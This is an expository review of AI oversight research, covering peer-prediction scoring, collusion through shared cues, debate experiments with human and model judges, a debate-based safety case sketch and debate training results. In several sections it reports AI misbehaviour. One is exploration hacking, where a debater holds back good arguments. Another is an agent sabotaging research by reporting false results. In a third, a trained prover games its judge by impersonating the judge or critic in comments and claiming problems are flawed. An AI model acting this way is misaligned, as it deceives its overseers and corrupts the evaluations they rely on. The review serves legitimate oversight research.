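A bonus for agreement pays reviewers more for approving everything than for honest work. Suppose half of all code changes are correct, and each of two reviewers judges both correct and faulty changes accurately 80% of the time, independently of the other. If they report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They would agree every time if they both approved every change.

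Honesty may not even be an equilibrium when faults are rare. Suppose 95% of changes are correct, and a reviewer sees what looks like a fault. The change is still 83% likely to be correct, and an honest colleague has about a 70% chance of approving it. The reviewer can therefore expect more agreement by withholding the objection.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a solution in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The organiser converts each report into a prediction of the colleague's report and pays for the accuracy of that prediction. In this example, "no" becomes a prediction that the colleague has a 70% chance of saying "yes", and "yes" becomes a prediction of 79%. Under a suitable scoring rule, reviewers get the highest expected payment when the prediction matches what they believe. If the colleague is honest, a reviewer who has seen a fault believes the chance of a "yes" is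 70%, so "no" is the better report. However, the organiser has to know how common faults are and how accurate the reviewers are. Approving everything also remains an equilibrium, and in this example it pays more than honesty.

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Prelec removed the need for the organiser to know these figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Reviewers who saw a fault predict that 30% of the group will say "no", and the others predict 21%. If a change is faulty, 80% of a large group will say "no", far more than either prediction. With Prelec's logarithmic score, a reviewer who saw a fault can expect to score about 0.09 by answering "no" and −0.19 by answering "yes", even though the change is probably correct. Accurate predictions of the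 group's answers earn a separate reward. The calculation depends on a large group whose members start from the same beliefs.

### Subtracting agreement across tasks

Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced another correction in 2013, which works when reviewers assess many changes. The organiser calculates how often two reviewers agree about the same change, then subtracts how often one's verdict on one change matches the other's verdict on a different change. Approving every change raises both rates equally, so a reviewer gains nothing by it.

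Return to the case where half of the changes are correct and reviewers have 80% accuracy. Honest reviewers agree on the same change with probability 0.68. Their verdicts on different changes match half the time by chance. Each therefore earns 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say "yes", the payment is 1 − 1 = 0. For two honest reviewers with accuracies p and q, the payment is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1) / 2

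A reviewer who raises their accuracy p from 80% to 90% by working harder earns 0.24 instead of 0.18, so the scheme rewards effort as well as honesty. The reward shrinks when faults are rare. If 95% of changes are correct, honest reviewers with 80% accuracy earn only about 0.034.

The table gives the payments when both reviewers follow the same rule, assuming that half of the changes are correct, half of the changes are short, and length is unrelated to correctness.

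| Rule that both reviewers follow | Match on the same change | Match on different changes | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Approve short changes only | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The serious problem is in the last row, where reviewers who both judge by length, which they can see with certainty, earn almost three times as much as they would by judging honestly, although length reveals nothing about the code. An honest reviewer earns nothing if a colleague judges only by length. The correction removes the incentive to give the same verdict every time, but it does not show which property of the changes the verdicts depend on.

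### Peer prediction with language models

These schemes were designed for short answers that an organiser can count. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend the idea to free text, using the fact that a language model can assign a probability to any text. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without and then with a second participant's answer to read. The second participant is the source, s, and the first is the target, t. The source earns

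log P(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log P(Aₜ)

where Aₛ and Aₜ are their answers. If reading the source's answer raises the target's probability from 10% to 40%, the source earns log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability, the source loses. An answer that every participant always gives earns nothing, because the expert could predict it already. The procedure goes through all pairs of participants and all experts, and adds up the results. It also scores the experts for accurate probabilities.

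The first theorem in the paper is a known result about this mechanism. If all participants and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any of them more. The second theorem allows their beliefs to differ, provided they come from the same distribution. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then gain more than ε by deviating alone from honesty if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

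16(I₀ + L₀)/ε · log( (I₀ + L₀)/ε + |𝒜|/δ )

Here I₀ limits how much one answer can change the probability of another, L₀ limits how much beliefs can differ between models, and |𝒜| is the number of possible answers. If I₀ and L₀ are 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four possible answers requires almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives about 1.6 million of each. A much smaller group may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

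Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any correct answers. Four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, one instructed to deceive, answered questions from 85 subject areas, and an expert model with 135 million parameters helped to score the answers. The researchers then used 120,000 pairs of these answers to train the model trained on deceptive answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

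Other tests compared honest and deceptive copies of the same model, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using experts with 135 million to 7 billion. They measured how well a score predicted which copies were honest. Peer prediction did this better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. Direct verdicts did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. In a separate test with models of up to 405 billion parameters, larger models received higher scores.

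This result is unusual, since most forms of oversight become harder as the gap in ability grows. One possible reason is that the expert only has to notice when one answer makes another more likely. It never decides whether an argument is convincing, so persuasive lies may have less effect. The method takes about 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor for 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judging. It also only ranks answers against each other, so the best-ranked answer may still be wrong.

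### Shared errors and collusion

Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems concern a participant who deceives alone, and that collusion requires more research. The training experiment also had only one deceptive participant, out of four. If three of the four had told the same lie, each one's answer would have helped the expert predict the other two, and the honest participant might have scored worst.

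The guarantee that honest reporting scores highest also assumes that each participant has one private answer, which it can report unchanged or transform by some rule. Two models that judge a text by its length are using a different signal, which they share. In the example with the two reviewers, honest reports would score about 0.07 under this scoring rule, but if both reviewers instead approved short changes, they would score about 0.69. The theorem doesn't cover this case, so models trained on these scores might learn to use such a cue.

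Models can rely on the same cue without agreeing to. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* points out that model judges share training data, come from the same families and undergo similar later training, so their errors may not follow the patterns that classical methods assume. Peer prediction encourages models to report what they believe. If training gave them the same false belief, their honest reports will repeat it, and those reports will be rewarded because each can be predicted from the others.

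The most accurate evaluator can receive the lowest score even when every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose two copies of one model are right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, while an unrelated model is right 90% of the time. If half of the changes are correct, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives each copy 0.50 when paired with the other copy and 0.24 when paired with the unrelated model, for an average of 0.37. The unrelated model receives 0.24 with either copy.

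Refusing to compare copies of the same model would remove their advantage here, but Kohli's results suggest that models from different companies also share many errors. In disputes over computation, a scheme can discourage collusion by requiring bonds and rewarding anyone who exposes it, because a judge can run the program to establish who was right, but evaluators who score each other have no such judge.

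An organiser who can find the truth for some of the changes can also check an unannounced sample and pay each reviewer for being right on it, minus the 0.50 that guessing would earn. An honest reviewer with 80% accuracy earns 0.30 on each checked change, and one who judges by length earns nothing. If the rate of pay is the same as for the other changes, the organiser must check more than 62% of all changes before a reviewer gains by abandoning the shared cue while the others keep using it. At ten times the rate, checking slightly more than one in seven is enough.

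## Experiments with judges who read a debate

Every guarantee for debate assumes that the judge can rule correctly on whatever point is left at the end. Researchers test how well people and language models do this by having them judge written debates on questions whose answers the researchers already know. The researchers hire people or prompt existing models to debate, without training them during the experiment, so the results concern debaters who have not learned to exploit a judge.

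### The usual design and its baselines

The judge must have less knowledge or ability than the debaters, so researchers may hide a text from the judge, choose a subject the judge has never studied, or use a weaker model as the judge. They usually assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other, and mainly measure how often judges pick the right one.

Some judges would have been right without a debate, so researchers need a baseline. One option is to have the judge answer alone. Another is consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer and nobody opposes it. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training on human approval, where a model presents its own case to the person who scores it.

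A judge's accuracy in consultancy depends partly on how the adviser's answer is chosen. In assigned consultancy, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether the adviser defends the right answer or the wrong one, so a judge who always believes the adviser will be right half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for whichever answer it thinks is right. If it is right 74% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too. Debate can therefore produce much more accurate judgments than assigned consultancy but do no better than open consultancy.

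Consultancy can also make a judge less accurate than having no help. If debate beats consultancy, it may do so only because it reduces accuracy less, so experiments also need to compare debate with a judge who answers alone.

### Debates about a hidden text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one written argument for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. People who knew the passage had written the arguments, and the judges had not read all of it. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, and neither did a round of counter-arguments in a second experiment the same year.

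Longer debates gave better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate a passage that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). With neither the passage nor a debate, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. Debate raised these figures to 76% and 88%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

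These gains may have come more from the evidence judges received than from watching one side refute the other. Judges who could not see the passage learned its contents from the debaters, who could quote from it, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. A debater with a false answer could choose misleading quotations but could not pass off invented ones as real.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with weaker models as judges, adding tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judges could see the whole problem. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every kind of task. Judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judges, but the results were mixed on tasks without a hidden text.

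### When the judge can see the whole problem

An AI system that submits a program or a proof usually has no secret document to quote from. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this case. A proposer writes a solution and defends it. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for that view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, uses the same solution and defence but has no critic.

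The code tasks were 976 programming-contest problems. The logic tasks were 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce the next grid exactly. A computer can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

They measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy because a judge who approves everything can look accurate. Suppose 74 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them is right 74% of the time but has not found a single fault. For each class of solution, correct or incorrect, F1 is

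F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in that class, FP the number it wrongly puts there, and FN the number it wrongly leaves out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two values. The judge who approves everything has an F1 of 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.43. If another judge catches 16 of the 26 faulty solutions and wrongly rejects six good ones, its accuracy is 84% and its macro-F1 is 0.78. A gain in macro-F1 can therefore be much larger than the gain in accuracy, and the two should not be compared directly.

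Debate clearly beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which a review of the transcripts found that the judge had done some checking of its own.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
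| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. All three successful pairs met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the results cannot show whether one condition would be enough. The successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the pattern instead.

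Every debater was better at checking solutions than at writing them, but some debaters' critiques still did not help their judges.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a transcript in which the critic changed the judge's verdict. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, so that the sizes of all its branches add up to a number s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic offered a case with n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried that input and rejected the program.

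In a transcript from the gpt-oss pair, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n was zero. The judge made a table of checks, but the row for zero described a special case that the program did not have. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence.

A second consultant did not have the same effect as a critic. When two consultants each defended their own solution, macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one. Extra text and computing time therefore do not explain the gain from debate, at least on the code tasks.

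Most of the improvement came from rejecting faulty solutions. On the three successful pairs, judges approved faulty solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy. When Opus 4.5 saw only a solution, it also rejected too many correct ones. After reading the critic's opening statement, it approved correct solutions 33 percentage points more often.

The gain from debate depends heavily on the baseline. For the larger Qwen pair, the original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example. Simpler instructions raised the score for consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77, halving the gain to 7.3 points. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the gain was 3.3 points under the original instructions and about 2 under the simpler ones. The score for debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout.

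On the successful pairs, the steady score of judges who saw the critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a user could have taken the critic's verdict without a judge. A separate judge is worth having if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to argue for what they believed. The experiment shows that a weak judge can use a good critic, which is easier than resisting a bad one.

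Later rounds of argument also made little difference. Judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The problems were short enough for the critic to name a decisive fault at once. The experiment therefore tests a single critique more than it tests the debate described in the theoretical protocols, where each round narrows the dispute until the judge can settle it.

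### People judging unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start with a mistaken belief. Their experiments had 507 participants and used ten specific questions about each of ten developments in science and technology that many people have not followed. One question was whether the Frontier supercomputer, in 2022, was the first public machine to perform a billion billion calculations per second or only reached a thousandth of that speed.

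Participants first said whether they thought the general development had happened, for example whether computers that fast existed. About half got this wrong. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate and chose again. In the debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy, participants instead questioned a single copy that defended one assigned statement.

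The table shows how often people were right before and after. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the procedure had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

| Procedure | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the same development | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
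| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the main debate group, 19 people changed from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 changed the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 changed to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy nevertheless raised people's average confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

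The headline rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% probably overstates the effect of debate. The group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could have occurred even if the debate had given them no useful information. The final accuracy is also not far above chance for a group of this size, since 92 people tossing coins would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

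The evidence is stronger if we include the two groups that later held discussions. Before those discussions, their members had read a debate alone and answered again, just as the main group did. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% among 324 people, with 58 changing to the right statement and 25 to the wrong one. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if debate had no effect. The combined gain of 10 points is smaller than the headline figure but much better supported.

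The advantage of debate over consultancy is less certain. The debate group's final accuracy was about nine points higher, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups' changes in accuracy differed by 19 points, which would arise by chance about one time in 30, before correcting for the number of comparisons. The procedures also differed in more than the presence of an opponent, because the consultancy participants asked questions while the debate participants only read.

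Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because people who were asked a different question afterwards were right about as often as those who were asked the same one. However, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups ranges from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with either full transfer or none.

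In the main debate group, people who started with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, and the others improved from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own. The researchers wrote all the statements and did not have experts verify them. One statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but someone who doubts this may have a stricter definition of an organ.

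### Panels of people and of models

To study voting, Carro and colleagues sorted existing participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after. Both increases were significant (p = 0.028).

Condorcet's theorem would predict most of this. If individuals are right 58.6% of the time after a debate and vote independently, a majority of three will be right 62.8% of the time. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups out of 72, which is too few to show that it works better. More confident judgments were right more often, though. In a combined sample, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 75% of those with a confidence rating of 85 or more. Only 28% of judgments had a rating that high.

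Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose by five points. In another experiment, each person talked with two language models that argued for opposite statements. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Model judges had less to learn because they already knew most of the answers. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after it read the debates (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068), and fell by a similar amount under consultancy. Changes for two Gemini models and GPT-4o were not significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% (p < 0.01), which is no better than chance.

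The researchers also instructed models to hold a right or a wrong general belief. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001) and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022). Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed, because copies with the right belief improved slightly while copies with the wrong one fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers had told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that keeps a false belief may therefore be following its assigned role, so these results are weak evidence of how models change their minds.

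Using a panel of models as judges did little to improve accuracy. Majority voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, but the gain was not statistically significant, and seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority, whether or not they were right.

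Seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate (p = 0.006), while discussion did not help seven copies of one model. Each judge on the mixed panels also had a different invented personal background, so it is unclear how much the variety of models contributed. The researchers did not test voting on mixed panels, which should work best according to the theory of independent errors.

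### Tricks that nobody answers

People may follow the more impressive argument instead of the better one. Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points in debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used one of four tricks: introducing a misleading first impression, committing logical fallacies, using technical jargon or arguing at greater length.

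The average shift has a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points (p = 0.002). The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was significant by itself. The experiment was too small to show which tricks work or whether some work better than others.

The researchers had also selected the altered debates for their effect on six language models. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on at least one model, and accidental jargon or padding may have less effect. Still, a debater trained to win would go through a similar selection, probably a longer one, so the figure is relevant to training.

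A more serious limitation is that the opponent never responded to the trick. Liu and colleagues altered one side's arguments but left the other side's speeches unchanged from the plain debate. A real opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that judges are open to such tricks, but not whether debate would correct the errors. It also had no consultancy group, in which the same tricks might have worked better.

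Exposing the trick might help judges. The 88 participants who correctly identified the side with the trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% among the rest (p = 0.014). But the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, so these participants may simply have been more careful readers.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference could also arise if the culprit was easier to recognise in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and four stories are too few to rule that out.

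### Withholding an answer that fails under questioning

A judge's verdict can also determine which answers a system reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) have one model, the prover, answer a multiple-choice question and support its choice with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model, the judge, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges the claim that looks weakest. The prover then defends that claim and may change its answer. The system reports an answer only if the judge accepts it and the prover has never changed it.

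The main test used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, the system reported answers to 77% of the questions and was right on 84.2% of those. Accuracy on the remaining questions was about 30 points lower. This implies the prover was right on about 77% of all questions, so withholding nearly a quarter of the answers raised accuracy by about seven points.

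With GPT-5.4 as prover and GPT-5.4-mini as judge, the system reported 43% of its answers, and 97.6% of those reported were correct. Overall accuracy works out to about 78%, almost the same as for the Claude pair, so the difference is in which answers the judge accepted. A user who can send the other 57% to an expert may prefer the stricter judge, but someone who needs an answer to most questions will not.

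On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection of expert questions, the answers accepted with weak pairs of models were no more accurate than the rejected ones, and sometimes less accurate. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to judges who did not know enough about the subject to recognise a bad argument. As in the code experiments, an ineffective judge still gives confident verdicts, so researchers can identify it only by testing it on questions with known answers.

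This method has no challenger, so the judge has to find the weak point itself. It is closer to open consultancy with questions than to debate. The prover also chooses which answer to argue for, so the results do not show what would happen with a prover trying to get a false answer accepted.

### Why the results disagree

Hidden information explains much of the difference between these results. Judges gained most when the debaters could show them an otherwise hidden text, and much less consistently when the judges could see everything. The contrast between human and model judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues also fits this explanation. No document was hidden from the human judges, but the debaters knew facts about supercomputers or nuclear fusion that the human judges did not. The larger model judges mostly knew these facts already. Hidden information is not enough by itself,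 however. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, brief arguments did not help judges who had read only part of the passage.

How much a debate helps depends on both the judge's knowledge and the judge's ability to check arguments. A judge who already knows as much as the debaters has little to gain, as the stronger Qwen judge showed. A judge who cannot follow or check an argument also gains nothing, as with gpt-oss-20B, and may do much worse, as with Gemma-3-4B. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is moderate. But they assume that the gap was largest for people, who did benefit. It may be more useful to treat knowledge and the ability to check arguments as separate, because people knew little about the topics but could follow a short argument about them.

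The evidence for an effect of prior beliefs is weaker, because people who started out wrong improved most but also had the most room to improve. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also sorted judges by prior belief and found smaller gains among people, who were more accurate to begin with. A model instructed to hold a belief is an uncertain substitute for a person who really holds one.

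Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. An experiment would need about 500 people in each group to detect a nine-point difference between debate and consultancy four times out of five, and Carro and colleagues had 92 and 80. Elasky and colleagues used many problems but only five pairs of models, which is a small sample for an explanation based on differences between the pairs. The two pairs without a significant gain could also have had a real gain of up to three to five points, which the experiment would often have missed.

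The debaters in these experiments may also have been too easy to judge. Carro and colleagues had to tell theirs to argue consistently, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards the same position. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when debaters were selected for persuasiveness, but their debates used verified quotations from a text the judge could not see, a setup that limits what a dishonest debater can do. A harder test would use a model rewarded over thousands of debates for convincing a particular judge of false answers.

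## Experiments that train models by debate

The theorems about debate describe players who already play well, but a developer has to train such players and then trust one of them with real work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by UK AISI, sets out the argument that would justify this trust. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet, and it concludes that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

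### From a sound game to an honest model

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. To limit the damage, the company runs it in a data centre with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, the agent sends out something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe enough consists of four claims:

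1. Training has brought both debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither could gain much by changing to any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Theorems such as the one for prover-estimator debate can support only the claim about equilibria. Whether training reaches an equilibrium depends on exploration, because training reinforces only the strategies that the debaters try. A model could deliberately avoid a strategy so that training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and gives the example of a debater that never uses certain good counter-arguments, to keep people from learning about them. The safety case therefore needs evidence that the debaters are not passing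 up large rewards, and nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One proposal is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent. If the prover's reward barely falls, the prover was probably not holding back. But the test is informative only if the opponent is not holding back either.

The claim about equilibria also requires good human input. Random errors by the human judges should average out during training, but systematic ones won't. In practice, a model would simulate the human judges, and it might misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained. UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, even though the sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements.

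An agent that behaved honestly in training may behave differently once deployed, either because it meets unfamiliar situations or because it was only pretending to be honest. The company would therefore put every answer and action through a debate and retrain the agent at regular intervals with the same rewards.

The last claim holds only when the stakes are low, meaning that a small number of bad actions cannot do serious harm. Suppose effective sabotage takes 20 bad actions, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, of which an average of 0.5%, or five, are bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 20 in one run is less than one in a million. But the average would also be five if a quarter of the runs had 20 bad actions each and the rest had none. The argument therefore requires a limit on how far errors can cluster, as well as a low average.

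### Early training experiments

Researchers trained models against a checker before they trained them to debate. Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021, in which a verifier learns to use help from a prover it cannot trust. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to school mathematics in 2024. They trained a small verifier on problems with known answers. They also trained a larger model to write either correct solutions or, when instructed, wrong ones that the verifier would accept. After training, people with little time found the correct solutions easier to check. Because the verifier learned from known answers, the method does not directly apply to questions without them.

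The first attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that such training helped. Its debaters argued about passages from the QuALITY reading-comprehension dataset that were hidden from the judge, and each had to defend a wrong answer half the time. Because the debaters did not choose their answers, this design can show whether judges pick the right side more often, but not whether a model learns to give better answers.

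### Training with and without a critic

In the main experiment by Kenton and colleagues, from August 2026, the prover chose its own answers. The model in training was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon overtook the judge, so a weaker model supervised a stronger one for most of the experiment.

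For each problem, the prover reasoned in private and then wrote a solution. The critic, the same model with different instructions, wrote a criticism of it. The judge read both texts and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The prover's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share, so six votes out of eight for the prover gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

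The baseline had no critic, and the judge read only the solution. As an upper reference, the researchers also trained the model with the answer key, giving it 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the other runs, they used the answer key only to measure the results. The table gives the highest accuracy on problems not used in training.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
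|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads the solution | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge who reads the solution and a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key, or two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, although an easy problem tends to produce several right answers. The answer-key result also comes from a single run, so the 45% is uncertain too.

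### How the judge went wrong

Accuracy in the baseline peaked early and then fell, while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward and would not know when to stop training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important in practice than the two extra points.

They measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

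MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Suppose 74 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 6 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.73. If the judge later accepts 73 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.37. The average reward has meanwhile risen from 0.76 to 0.93, although the prover is no better at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues define judge hacking as a fall in this coefficient during training. It fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer in the debates.

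The prover in the baseline learned to insert comments in which it impersonated the judge or the critic. At 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and declared some problems flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, the prover did not develop the same habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

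Tricks of this kind work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This may explain why the model did much better on the training problems than on new ones when the answer key supplied the reward, but only slightly better when a judge supplied it. This contrast was greater when the model trained on a fifth of the problems. If learning to fool a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

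The debate runs also learned more slowly by design. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of the baseline value. Only half of each batch trained the prover's solutions. Slower learning would delay judge hacking even if the critic contributed nothing, so it may explain part of the debate runs' stability, though it less plausibly explains their higher peak.

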